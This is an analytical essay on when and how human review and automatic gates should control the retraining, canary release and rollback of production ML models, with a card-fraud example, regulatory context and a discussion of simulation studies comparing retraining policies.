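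In the earlier estimates for a fraud team, review takes six hours and each hour of delay to a good run costs €500. If training takes four hours and costs €200, training during the review shortens the wait from ten hours to six. At a 40% chance that retraining is right, this on average saves €800 and wastes €120 on challengers that the reviewer rejects. Stopping the pipeline before training makes more sense when runs are expensive, or when a useless run would block a useful one, as in Dasari's simulator.

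### Before the challenger scores live payments

The team can now test the challenger itself, but if the test records contain the same fault as the training records, a faulty challenger can beat the incumbent, as in the earlier example of failed lookups.

A fixed, clean test set of labelled payments from a period the team has checked would reveal the problem before release. The team never trains on these payments, and no automatic job may replace them. In the lookup example, the challenger would do worse on this set, just as it did after the repair. If the labels don't depend on any model, the set can also expose errors that a feedback loop has copied into newer labels.

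But a fixed set of old payments can't show whether the challenger has learned a real change correctly. Suppose a new marketplace lowers the fraud rate of one type of foreign payment from 8 per 1,000 to 2. The incumbent still predicts 8 and the challenger predicts 2. The challenger's squared error is 0 on new payments and 36 on the old set, while the incumbent's is 36 on new payments and 0 on the old set. A rule that required the challenger to beat the incumbent on the old set would block the update that the team needs.

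The two tests are therefore most useful together:

| Challenger on recent payments | Challenger on the clean set | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | As good | It has improved without losing anything | Start a canary |
| Better | Worse | A regime change, a passing anomaly or a data fault | Find the cause first |
| No better | As good | Retraining achieved nothing | Keep the incumbent |
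| No better | Worse | Training failed or the data were poor | Discard the challenger |

The second row is where a reviewer is most valuable, because neither test can tell the three causes apart.

The clean set has to be large. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, 10,000 payments would contain about 20 frauds. If a model finds 70% of them, the standard error of that figure is about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 frauds, which would require about 500,000 payments, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. Even a large set becomes less reliable if the team uses it to choose among many challengers, since some will do well by luck.

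If the team also stores the raw records behind the clean set, it can run them through the current software and compare the resulting features with the stored ones. Any difference must come from the software, because the payments haven't changed. This test would expose a country field broken by the bank's own code, but not a fault in a shop's terminal or a new definition at a payment processor.

The review of practitioners' guidelines recommends that a person approve the model before deployment. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes pipelines that require this approval only in consequential cases. That seems sensible for a team that retrains daily, because a person who approves an almost identical model every morning will probably stop looking closely. Once a model is finished, each hour of review also delays its deployment.

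### During the canary

A canary shows how the challenger behaves with live features and traffic. It can reveal faults that an offline test doesn't reproduce, such as a feature that the live system supplies in different units.

Sadeghian and colleagues release the challenger in two stages. It first handles 20% of records, then all of them while the incumbent makes predictions in the background for comparison. The system rolls back if the challenger does worse than the incumbent by more than a set margin, or worse than a trivial model that always predicts the most common class. The comparison with the trivial model is necessary because drift may have degraded the incumbent so badly that even a broken challenger can beat it.

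To gain full promotion, the challenger must also pass a test based only on the cases where exactly one model was right:

z = (n_c − n_i) / √(n_c + n_i)

Here n_c is the number of cases that only the challenger got right, and n_i is the number that only the incumbent got right. The default requires z to be at least 1. With 60 cases against 40, z is 2 and the challenger passes, while with 52 against 48, z is 0.4 and the incumbent stays. A challenger that was no better than the incumbent would still pass about 16% of the time, so this isn't a strict standard.

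If the fault is still present, a canary can favour the wrong model for the same reason as an offline test.

Label delay makes canaries slow. At Sadeghian and colleagues' default settings, a full cycle of adaptation takes about 6,390 records from the start of the drift, and the two canary stages account for 3,700 of them. In card fraud, a stage that waited for most chargebacks would last about a month. This delay is a drawback, and in Sadeghian and colleagues' experiments, removing the canary often improved the overall result when retraining required few resources.

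Some failures can be detected without labels. A challenger that puts every payment in the same class is probably broken if the incumbent's predictions on the same payments still vary. Strong disagreement between the models isn't enough on its own to reject the challenger, because if the relation between features and outcomes has reversed, a correct challenger will disagree with the outdated incumbent on almost every case.

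### After full release

Once the challenger is in full service, the team gradually receives labels, investigators' findings and customers' complaints. It can use these to discover problems that take time to appear, such as a model that misses real foreign fraud after engineers have repaired the country field. Rolling back the model won't undo actions that investigators have already taken based on its bad scores.

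The practitioners' guidelines advise an automatic rollback if the new component performs worse than the old one. For a fair comparison, the old model has to keep scoring the same payments in the background. Otherwise, a month with little fraud could make a good new model look worse than the old one.

Restoring the model file alone may not be enough. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* argues that a rollback should restore the full configuration, including the feature definitions and data transformations the model depends on. Suppose the old model was trained when "foreign" meant a shop abroad, and the bank now uses the word for payments in another currency. If the team restores only the old model, the model will apply its old rule to a field with a new meaning.

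### A separate approval for the reference window

Many pipelines replace the detector's reference window whenever they deploy a new model. Approving the model and approving the window are different decisions, however, and they can have different answers:

| Situation | Model | Reference window |
|---|---|---|
| A new marketplace has become popular | Retrain | Replace it with data from after the change |
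| More people travel in August, but errors are steady | Keep | Use data from earlier Augusts |
| A ticket sale lasts three days | Keep | Keep |
| The country field is broken and nobody can repair it for months | Retrain as a stopgap | Keep the clean window |

In the last case, the team accepts a model trained on faulty records because the alternative is worse. It keeps the clean window because a faulty one would cause alarms about healthy data after the repair. Until the repair, the team will have to mute the known alarm, and the mute should have an end date.

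Frequent small updates can also hide a large change. If the share of foreign payments rises from 20% to 35% at one percentage point a month, and the team adopts a new reference window each month, the population stability index, calculated with payments divided into foreign and domestic, never exceeds 0.001. Measured against the original window, the index reaches about 0.115, above the usual lower limit of 0.1. A team can avoid this by keeping one old window as a permanent second reference.

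The person who approves a new window should check that no alarm is open for the period it covers and that it contains no quarantined records. Approval can usually wait, because an outdated window mainly causes extra alarms, while a faulty one can suppress the alarms that would reveal the mistake.

### When nobody answers

Every approval step needs a default for when the reviewer is unavailable. *Anomaly Detection for Incident Response at Scale* (Wang, Tangirala and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Walmart whose default is to let the pipeline continue. The system monitors the health of the company's business and software. During a three-month validation, it served predictions from more than 3,000 models to more than 25 teams.

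A daily job looks for drift in each model, using five statistical measures and the number of anomalies the model has reported. When it finds a faulty model, it sends the customer a Slack message with a graph of the model before and after retraining. Retraining starts when the customer approves or when a timeout expires. The paper's overview mentions only the customer's consent, and the paper's one sentence on the timeout doesn't give its length.

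The graph is a good idea because the customers know their own business and many know little about machine learning. It could also mislead them. The models train on 21 days of data, so a three-day incident would make up 14% of the training set. A retrained model might treat part of the incident as normal, and the graph would then show fewer anomalies, which would look like an improvement.

Retraining after a timeout is still a reasonable choice for this system. If the daily check flagged 1% of the models, it would send about 30 messages a day, and without a timeout, every ignored message would leave a model flagged as faulty in service. Fixed thresholds also serve as a backup in extreme cases. Wang and colleagues report that the product covered 63% of major incidents and reduced the average time to detect them by more than seven minutes. These results are for the whole product, so they don't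 show whether the approval step or its timeout helped.

Sadeghian and colleagues chose the opposite default for their canary. If the labels don't arrive in time, the system rolls back and sends an alert, because it would otherwise promote an unverified model.

The better default depends on the harm each error would do. The fraud team estimates that a bad run would cost €50,000 and that wrongly blocking a good one would cost €40,000. Under the earlier rule for blocking a model, the pipeline should then continue without an answer only if the chance that retraining is right is above 56%. If a canary on a fifth of the traffic would catch the bad model, the harm might be only €10,000, and the threshold would fall to 20%. A timeout is therefore much safer when it leads to a limited trial than to full release. This assumes the canary can detect the fault, which isn't true of every fault.

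A reviewer's silence is also evidence about whether retraining is right. Suppose the chance that it is right is 60% before review. The reviewer approves 70% of good runs before the timeout but rejects only 40% of bad ones, since faults take longer to diagnose. Among the unanswered cases, the chance that retraining is right is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. The team should then keep the pipeline stopped, although 60% would have justified continuing. If reviewers instead reject bad runs faster than they approve good ones, silence raises the chance that retraining is right.

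Reviewers may be least likely to respond when the data are worst. During a major outage, they are probably repairing the system, so a timeout would release models trained on data from the outage. A simple safeguard is to pause all timeouts while an incident is open.

A fraud team might choose these defaults:

| Decision | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Admit suspect records | Keep them out | The team can add them later |
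| Start training | Continue | The challenger isn't in use yet |
| Start a canary after good results on both test sets | Continue | A fault is less likely and the trial limits the harm |
| Start a canary after conflicting results | Wait and call a second reviewer | The cause is still unknown |
| Expand a canary without enough labels | Return to the incumbent | Nobody has verified the challenger |
| Replace the reference window | Keep the old one | A faulty window can hide later alarms |

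If retraining stays paused until a reviewer releases it, the process needs a deadline for contacting someone else. Otherwise, an unanswered message could keep a stale model in service for months.

### Holds, overrides and records

After a rollback, the drift that triggered the retraining often remains, so the detector may soon start the same job again. A hold prevents this by temporarily blocking retraining.

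Sadeghian and colleagues use two kinds of hold after a rollback. If corrupt data caused the rollback, they use a hard hold, which nobody can override and which ends after 200 clean records in a row or when a time limit expires. If poor performance caused it, they use a soft hold, which allows an emergency override. A single long hold for both cases would prevent repeated retraining on corrupt data, but it could also leave the system unable to respond to severe drift soon after the rollback.

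The override requires a minimum wait after the rollback, enough labels, clean data and a much larger loss of accuracy than retraining normally requires. The loss must be larger because the normal threshold is probably still met, and the system would otherwise repeat the run that just failed.

A large payment company would need to change the conditions for ending the hard hold. At 100,000 payments a day, 200 records take about three minutes, so the hold could end between two bursts of an intermittent fault. The hold also ends at its time limit even if the data are still corrupt.

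Because labels arrive late, faulty payments can enter the training data weeks after the repair, so a hold based only on the live feed could end too soon. It is safer to release the hold only after someone has confirmed the repair, the feed has stayed clean for a set time, and the next training set contains no records from the fault.

People also need a way to override a hold, for example when thieves exploit a weakness while it is in place. A sensible rule is that someone other than the person requesting the release must approve it, and that the release expires unless someone renews it. The existing model should stay ready for use in case the decision is wrong.

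To reverse any of these decisions, the team needs records of:

- the training records for each model, including any that left quarantine and the reason
- the versions of the model, the feature code and the data transformations
- the reference window and alarm thresholds in force
- the alarm, the evidence and the reviewer's verdict
- who released the stop and when, or that a timeout released it
- the last configuration that the team knows to be sound

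If a reviewer wrongly releases three days of faulty payments, these records show which later models were trained on them. Recording timeouts separately from approvals is also important, because a log that shows only "released" makes an unread message look like a person's decision.

### Models that learn from every record

Some models have no separate retraining job and instead change a little whenever a labelled record arrives. A Hoeffding tree, for instance, is a decision tree that grows as data come in, and an adaptive random forest replaces individual trees when it detects drift. A stop placed only before full retraining doesn't block these updates.

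A model that updates on every new label can learn a fault within hours. Suppose it estimates the fraud rate of foreign payments and moves its estimate 0.1% of the way towards each new label. After n records from a broken feed, it has moved, on average, a share 1 − 0.999ⁿ of the way to the faulty value. If labels for 20,000 payments marked as foreign arrive each day, the model has moved 63% of the way after 72 minutes. If a reviewer takes six hours, it will have moved more than 99% of the way by then, although nobody has approved any retraining.

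Sadeghian and colleagues note that models that learn from each record cannot detect and reverse an update that made them worse. The team running the model therefore has to add the stops around it. The team can check each record before the update, or save a copy of the model every hour and restore an earlier one if necessary. It can also let a hidden copy learn continuously and transfer that copy's weights to the live model once a day, after a test. This restores the promotion stop but gives up some of the speed gained by learning from each record.

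Stored features create a similar gap in ordinary pipelines. A cardholder's average spending changes with every payment, so a faulty amount can affect live scores even while all retraining is on hold.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The article doesn't specify where the pipeline should stop, what test to apply or who must approve a release. It also doesn't settle whether a model that its developer rebuilds every night counts as continuing to learn.

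*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one source of distribution shift, alongside changes in data collection such as a new X-ray machine. The Act's special rule covers only feedback loops, so a fault caused by the new machine would come under Article 15's general duties on accuracy and robustness.

SpringLex's *Article 14 Human oversight* reproduces the opening of Article 14, which requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the article's later provisions, these people must be able to disregard or reverse an output and halt the system, and they should be aware of automation bias. These powers apply to a working system and its outputs, so a loan officer might be able to overrule every score but have no say in whether the model is retrained.

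Article 43 of the Act requires a new conformity assessment for a substantial modification, but changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in the original assessment.

The duties in Articles 14 and 15 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in service by the applicable date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether routine retraining could count as a significant design change. The card-fraud model in the running example would probably not be subject to these duties at all, because Annex III excludes fraud detection from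 its credit-scoring entry.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers plan updates in advance. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that a plan sets out the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each one, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. Other changes may still need a new application.

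For a model that warns of sepsis, such a plan might allow retraining on new hospital data if the model still finds 85% of cases in a fixed test set. Adding a new blood test as an input would probably fall outside the plan. The manufacturer has to choose its tests before the first alarm, which makes them harder to relax under pressure. But the guidance consists of recommendations, and a plan could have all three parts without requiring anyone to diagnose why the data changed. The manufacturer would then decide whether a person approves each update.

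US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, so it would normally include a fraud model at such a bank. It excludes simple hand-written rules and generative AI.

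The guidance says validation generally takes place before a model's first use. If an urgent business need prevents this, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. This resembles an emergency override followed by a canary release. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get changes made. An engineer who approves their own challenger model wouldn't meet that description.

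Supervisors can't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. Under the guidance, the timing of validation can depend on how often and how much a model changes. The guidance has no rule for when a retrained version needs new validation, so a bank that retrains every day has to set that rule itself.

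## Whether gated retraining beats automatic retraining in controlled comparisons

Every stop described so far delays some good models and discards others. The stops are worth having only if they prevent more harm than they cause. One way to test this is to run a gated policy and an automatic one on the same data, as Sadeghian and colleagues did in detail. Contrary to their prediction, their gated policy did not beat every simpler one.

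### Seven policies on thirteen streams

The Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR) policy combines parts that earlier sections described separately: the three conditions for retraining, the alert sent when drift is detected but another condition fails, the two-stage canary, and the hard and soft holds after a rollback.

The study compares RAR with six other policies:

- never retrain
- retrain on a schedule, every 2,700 records
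- retrain and deploy whenever the detector ADWIN signals drift
- send alerts but never retrain
- retrain whenever ADWIN signals drift, then run the canary
- retrain after a drift signal only if the expected gain exceeds the cost

In the main tests, all seven use a Hoeffding tree that stays fixed between retraining runs, and each label arrives 800 records after the prediction. Eight of the 13 data streams are real public data on electricity prices, weather, flight delays, forest cover, poker hands and insect sensors. The other five are copies of these with a change or fault added at a known point. None of the streams is about fraud.

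Each policy gets a score called net utility:

U = correct predictions − C_r·N_r − C_a·N_a − C_b·N_b

N_r, N_a and N_b are the numbers of retraining runs, alerts and rollbacks. C_r, C_a and C_b are the costs of a single run, alert and rollback, in units of the cost of one wrong prediction. By default, an alert costs 5% as much as a retraining run, and a rollback costs 20% as much. The ratio ρ is the cost of a retraining run divided by the cost of a wrong prediction.

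Suppose a policy makes 90,000 correct predictions with five retraining runs, 20 alerts and two rollbacks. At ρ = 1, these actions subtract 5 + 1 + 0.4 = 6.4 units from the score, leaving 89,993.6. At ρ = 100, they subtract 640 units.

Sadeghian and colleagues used values of ρ from 0.1 to 5 in their main comparison and later concluded that this range was too low. Throughout the range, the cost of actions changes the score by well under 1%. They could still calculate scores at higher costs without new simulations, because ρ affects the actions of only one policy.

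Each policy ran 30 times on each stream. The runs differ only in which records the first canary stage sends to the challenger, so a policy without a canary gives the same result every time. A win in all 30 runs therefore shows that the result doesn't depend on that selection, but it isn't 30 independent confirmations.

### How long one adaptation takes

A gated policy can help only if it finishes adapting before the next change. Sadeghian and colleagues estimate the length of a full cycle, in records from the start of the drift, as

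L ≈ max(L_D, τ + θ·W_train) + (τ + W₁/p₁) + (τ + W₂)

L_D is the detector's delay and τ is the label delay. W_train is the length of the training window, and θ is the share of the window that must have labels. W₁ and W₂ are the numbers of labelled records that the two canary stages need, and p₁ is the challenger's share of traffic in the first stage.

The defaults are τ = 800, θ = 0.7, W_train = 2,700, W₁ = 300, p₁ = 0.2 and W₂ = 600. If the detector fires before enough labels have arrived, the calculation is:

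| Step | Calculation | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for training labels | 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 | 2,690 |
| First canary stage | 800 + 300/0.2 | 2,300 |
| Second canary stage | 800 + 600 | 1,400 |
| Full cycle | | 6,390 |

The 6,390 records include three label delays, which total 2,400 records. In a fraud pipeline where labels take 30 days to arrive, these three waits alone would last 90 days.

The researchers predicted that RAR would do badly where the next drift arrives before the cycle ends. Seven streams were suitable for testing this at ρ = 1. RAR beat detector-triggered retraining on two of the three streams where the cycle was short enough. It lost on three of the four where the cycle was too long, and the fourth had no clear winner. This fits the prediction, but seven streams is a small sample, and one of RAR's two wins became a loss when the researchers replaced the tree with naive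 Bayes, a simpler type of model.

### Where RAR won and lost

At ρ = 1, either scheduled or detector-triggered retraining had the best average score on each stream, sometimes in a tie. RAR beat detector-triggered retraining on three streams and lost to it on nine, once by only 0.1 units. Neither clearly won on the remaining stream.

The gates allowed useful retraining. On eight streams, RAR clearly beat the policy of never retraining. Its largest lead on real data was 135,321 units, on a forest-cover stream of 581,012 records.

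RAR also retrained much less often than detector-triggered retraining before the change added to each stream. Over 30 runs on a copy of the electricity data with one abrupt change added, RAR retrained an average of 2 times per run before the change, compared with 17 for detector-triggered retraining. Across all five altered streams, RAR retrained before the added change between about one eighth and one third as often.

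These early runs may have been needed, because the original data also contain real drift. RAR still scored lower than detector-triggered retraining on four of the five altered streams at ρ = 1. On the stream with the abrupt change, it scored 1,225 units lower.

The subtle fault described earlier evades RAR's corruption filter, so it tested whether the canary would stop models trained on faulty records. In 22 of the 30 runs, RAR rolled back at least one challenger for poor performance after the fault began. It still lost to detector-triggered retraining in all 30, by an average of 25,819 units on a stream of 539,383 records. It also lost every run to scheduled retraining and to detector-triggered retraining with a canary.

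RAR did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, there was a range of ρ in which it beat the schedule, detector-triggered retraining and never retraining all at once:

| Stream | RAR's lead over detector-triggered retraining at ρ = 1 | Range of ρ in which RAR beat all three |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, with a temporary fault and then an abrupt change | +207 | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | −28,792 | 146 to 1,706 |
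| Forest cover, with gradually increasing label noise | −28,020 | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity, with an abrupt change | −1,225 | 237 to 961 |

Below each range, RAR saves too little on retraining to make up for its lower accuracy, and above it, never retraining is better. Four other streams had no such range, and results on the remaining five varied from run to run.

A team can roughly estimate its own ρ. If a retraining run costs €200, as in the earlier fraud example, and a false alert wastes €5 of an investigator's time, ρ is 40. If the typical error is instead a missed fraud that costs €100, ρ is 2. Both values are below all four ranges. With a retraining run that costs €2,000, ρ for false alerts would be 400, which is within all four.

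### Why the gates lost

RAR trains its challengers on less data than the ungated policies do. It can retrain as soon as 70% of the labels in its window have arrived, which is 1,890 records at the default settings, while the ungated policies use 2,700. All of RAR's training records come from after the estimated start of the drift. Excluding older records is worth the smaller sample when those records have become misleading. When the features are corrupt but the relation to be learned hasn't changed, RAR excludes useful data with no benefit.

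The choice of model also lowered accuracy. On flight data with an obvious fault, the Hoeffding tree was 54.3% accurate, while naive Bayes with the same policy was 58.3% accurate. The tree struggled with a flight field that had 6,585 distinct values. Switching to naive Bayes would have gained 21,573 correct predictions, almost as much as the 22,796 units by which RAR trailed detector-triggered retraining on that stream.

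The canary also seems to reject challengers that would have helped, probably because it is too short to recognise a small improvement. Suppose a challenger is one percentage point more accurate than the incumbent, and exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of records. To be promoted, the challenger needs a value of at least 1 for z, the statistic that compares the two models on those records. Over the 600 records of the second stage, its expected value is

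600 × 0.01 / √(600 × 0.10) ≈ 0.77

The canary would therefore reject this better model about 59% of the time. Over the next 10,000 records, the model would have made 100 more correct predictions, while at ρ = 1, training it was equivalent to losing one correct prediction.

When Sadeghian and colleagues removed the canary from RAR, the score at ρ = 1 rose on 11 of the 13 streams. It fell by 286 units on one and didn't change on the poker data. On the forest-cover data, RAR without a canary retrained 99 times per run, up from 61, and scored 14,242 units higher. RAR can roll back only during a canary, so removing the canary also removes every rollback, and the test can't separate the effects of the two.

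A second comparison points the same way. Adding the canary to detector-triggered retraining lowered the score on 11 streams and raised it on one.

Neither comparison shows how many of the rejected challengers were actually better. The researchers had planned to score each challenger and its incumbent on the next 5,000 records, which would have answered this. They cancelled the test because 167 of the 5,850 challengers had fewer than 5,000 records left, and they hadn't decided in advance how to handle those cases.

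Both weaknesses matter more when the penalty for retraining is low. If that penalty is no larger than the penalty for one wrong prediction, even a slightly better model makes up for it almost immediately. Retraining too often then does little harm, but a policy that waits loses accuracy on every record in the meantime.

The two corruption streams also favoured automatic retraining because their faults last until the end of the data. Only one of the 13 streams has an added fault that ends. On that stream, RAR beat detector-triggered retraining by 207 units, but with naive Bayes it lost by 4,050, so the evidence on temporary faults is thin and inconsistent.

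The same stream was meant to test whether RAR's two kinds of hold work better than one fixed pause, but it couldn't because neither version was on hold when the real change arrived. Sadeghian and colleagues then built another stream, in which the change came 500 records after a fault had ended. In all 30 runs, a fixed pause of 5,000 records was still blocking retraining, while RAR's hard hold had already ended because the data were clean again. RAR scored 2,027 units higher. The researchers point out that both versions would have been on hold if the change had come 200 records earlier. The result shows that a hold tied to clean data can help, but not how often it would.

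Better settings might improve RAR, but it isn't clear which ones. The researchers tried 21 changes to individual settings, and ten helped on one group of streams and hurt on another. Sending the challenger 10% of traffic instead of 20% in the first canary stage gained 12,384 units on the corrupted flight data and lost 2,945 on the electricity data with a temporary fault. A team would have to tune the gates on its own data.

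### What the score leaves out

RAR's supporters could reply that gates exist to prevent disasters, and that a score based on correct predictions gives disasters too little weight. The score does count a missed fraud and a false alert as equally bad, so, like the error rate, it is a poor measure when fraud is rare. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of the policies could change if some errors are worse than others.

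The score also doesn't depend on when errors happen. Suppose policy A makes 10,000 errors spread evenly over 100,000 payments. Policy B makes only 9,500, so it scores better, but 900 of them fall within a single stretch of 1,000 payments. That cluster could overwhelm the investigators or give thieves an opportunity. If an error in that stretch does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as an ordinary error, policy A is better.

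The researchers recorded some measures of severe failure, including the largest drop in accuracy, measured over 500 records at a time. RAR's largest drop was smaller than that of detector-triggered retraining on five streams, larger on six and the same on two. On the stream with a temporary fault, RAR had the better score but the larger drop, 75 percentage points against 65. These figures don't show a consistent protective effect that the main score missed.

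Another measure was the worst of the 30 runs. On the insect stream with abrupt changes, RAR's average score was 2,769 units above that of detector-triggered retraining, but its worst run was 4,248 units below. These runs all use the same data, so they can't show how a policy copes with a rare event missing from it. If one retraining in 200 led to a disaster, a stream with 20 retrainings would have a 90% chance of containing no disasters. Measuring how well a policy protects against rare events would require testing it on many different faults.

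### Fixed schedules against drift triggers

A simple schedule also did well in Dasari's experiments, which had no gates. The 3,933 simulated runs compared retraining at fixed intervals, retraining when the recent error rate passed a threshold, retraining when ADWIN signalled drift, and never retraining. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream. In the main tests, a new model took 11 to 520 records to enter service. The models were linear classifiers, and labels arrived immediately.

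The table shows average accuracy after the start of drift on artificial streams of 10,000 records. The drift began halfway through, and the models stayed fixed between retraining runs.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

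Under abrupt and gradual drift, the schedule beat both triggers by about 9 to 16 percentage points. The triggers did better under recurring drift, when the data switched between two patterns every 1,000 records, but the difference could have been due to chance. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on real data about network intrusions and loan defaults.

The triggers did worse than the schedule because they used their retraining budgets badly. When new models were deployed quickly, the error threshold used an average of 11.7 retraining runs on noise before an abrupt drift and had none left afterwards. ADWIN triggered too rarely and used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. A schedule avoids both problems by spacing its runs evenly. With 20 runs, it retrains every 500 records, so one run always comes soon after the drift begins. The budget limit therefore helps the schedule,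 since a false alarm would do less harm if it didn't use up a later run.

Delaying a new model's deployment can improve accuracy by itself, which makes it harder to show that human review works. When new models took 520 records to enter service, the error-threshold policy's accuracy after abrupt drift was 71.7%, compared with 49.3% when they took 11. Retraining runs can't overlap in the simulator, so the longer delay kept the policy from wasting its retraining budget. It retrained 3.7 times before the drift and 4.2 times after it. A reviewer who took a day to answer every alarm could produce a similar improvement without diagnosing anything.

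When the model also learned from each new label, none of 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice, compared with 44 of 54 when the model stayed fixed. The first result depends on immediate labels, which a fraud team doesn't have.

Dasari didn't simulate data faults, which could affect both of the methods that did well. The experiments are a good reason to prefer scheduled retraining to a noisy trigger, but they don't show that a team can skip data checks.

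### Policies that weigh cost or risk

A policy can also compare the expected benefit of retraining with its cost. One of RAR's rivals does this by retraining after a drift signal only if

Δ·H ≥ ρ

where Δ is the estimated loss of accuracy and H is the expected number of records until the next drift signal. If accuracy has fallen by three points and the next signal should come in 5,000 records, retraining could save 150 errors. The policy would retrain at ρ = 100 but not at ρ = 200.

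When retraining costs were low, this policy beat RAR on ten of the 13 streams at ρ = 1 and ten at ρ = 10. At ρ = 100, RAR was ahead on five streams. At ρ = 1,000, RAR won by a wide margin on the forest-cover data, where the cost-aware policy had almost stopped retraining and its accuracy had dropped to 42.5%. Sadeghian and colleagues partly attribute such wins to the cost-aware policy's poor estimate of H.

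Like the economic test described earlier, this rule can't tell a data fault from a change worth learning.

Other researchers have developed more advanced rules. According to Dasari, *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) formalises the choice as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. Dasari notes that research of this kind largely ignores the time needed to train and release a model. Sadeghian and colleagues criticise three other methods for retraining on a limited budget because they decide when to retrain but can't send an alert or roll back.

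Lamaakal and colleagues propose controllers that choose a response based on the upper bound on the error rate described earlier. If the bound is at most 20%, the system can carry on as normal, make a small adjustment or request more labels. If it is higher, the fallback takes over and the system schedules a rollback or retraining.

They tested this on hospital images, on drawings and photographs of objects, and on artificially altered pictures. These are the reported results for the hospital images, where a violation is a time step with an error rate above 20%:

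| Policy | Total cost | Violations | Steps until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Controller without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Controller with the bound | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

On these figures, checking a few labels before trusting the model is well worth it. The controller with the bound also had the fewest violations on the other two streams, with one on one stream and none on the other.

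But the numbers don't fit the method as the paper describes it. The upper bound is the error rate in the sample plus a margin of at least

√( ln(π²n²/(6δ)) / (2n) )

where n is the number of labels and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The system checks at most 64 labels at a time, and δ is 5%. The margin is then about 30 percentage points, so the bound would exceed 20% even if every prediction in the sample were correct. The controller would have to stay in its fallback mode permanently. To get out, it would need more than 170 labels without a single error.

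The reported costs are also inconsistent. Scheduled retraining costs 12 units every 1,200 steps, so a total of 41.5 implies a stream of at least 3,600 steps. Constant adaptation costs one unit per step, so its total should be at least 3,600, but the table lists 58. The totals may be on a different scale, or the experiments may have used other settings. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the results are weak evidence that the bound works.

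### Why these results don't measure human review

None of these simulations includes a person who works out why an alarm went off. In RAR, each alert carries a fixed penalty and makes the system monitor more closely for a while, but nobody investigates, repairs a data feed or changes the decision. The policy that sends alerts and never retrains therefore makes the same predictions as the policy that does nothing, and the alert penalty can only lower its score.

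The assumed price of an alert is also very low for a person's time. It is 5% of the cost of a retraining run, or €10 if a run costs €200, whereas one review in the earlier fraud example cost €1,000.

Dasari simulated no alerts or approvals. Lamaakal and colleagues allow individual predictions to be handed to a human reviewer at a flat cost of 0.3 units, but the reviewer doesn't decide whether a drift alarm should lead to retraining. The paper also describes no simulated reviewer who could be slow or wrong.

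RAR's losses are therefore evidence against its automatic gates, at least when retraining takes few resources. They count against human review only as far as it shares the same drawbacks, such as delay and the rejection of good models. Unlike RAR, a reviewer could find the broken country field and have it repaired.

A first experiment could use a simulated reviewer instead of real people. Researchers could add regime changes, passing anomalies and data faults to real streams, with some faults ending partway through, and simulate a perfect reviewer who knows each cause and answers immediately. If this reviewer did little better than automatic retraining, there would be no point in recruiting real ones. If it did much better, the researchers could add delays and mistakes until the advantage disappeared, which would show how fast and accurate a real reviewer would have to be.

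A second experiment would need real reviewers. They would investigate replayed alarms using release logs, shop addresses and a calendar of events, while the simulated pipeline kept running. The same alarms would also go to several policies without a reviewer:

| Policy | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Detector-triggered retraining | Whether review helps at all |
| Fixed schedule | Whether the drift alarm is needed |
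| A delay as long as the review | Whether the benefit comes from waiting |
| Blocking every suspicious run | Whether the diagnosis adds anything |
| Automatic gates alone | Whether a person adds anything to them |

The researchers would need to measure errors both during the fault and after the repair, and to assign realistic costs to missed fraud and reviewers' time. They should also report the worst week, since an average could hide it. The share of alarms caused by faults should be realistic too, because reviewers who expect a fault every time may catch more faults than they would at work.

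A one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power would need about 50 planted faults to distinguish a reviewer who catches 70% of them from one who blocks half of all runs at random. If a third of the alarms came from faults, the trial would need about 150 alarms, and reviewing them at six hours each would take about 900 hours. It would need more alarms if each reviewer handled several, because one person's verdicts tend to be alike. The researchers could save time by limiting each review to two hours. They would then be measuring how well people review in a hurry, which may be closer to how on-call engineers work.
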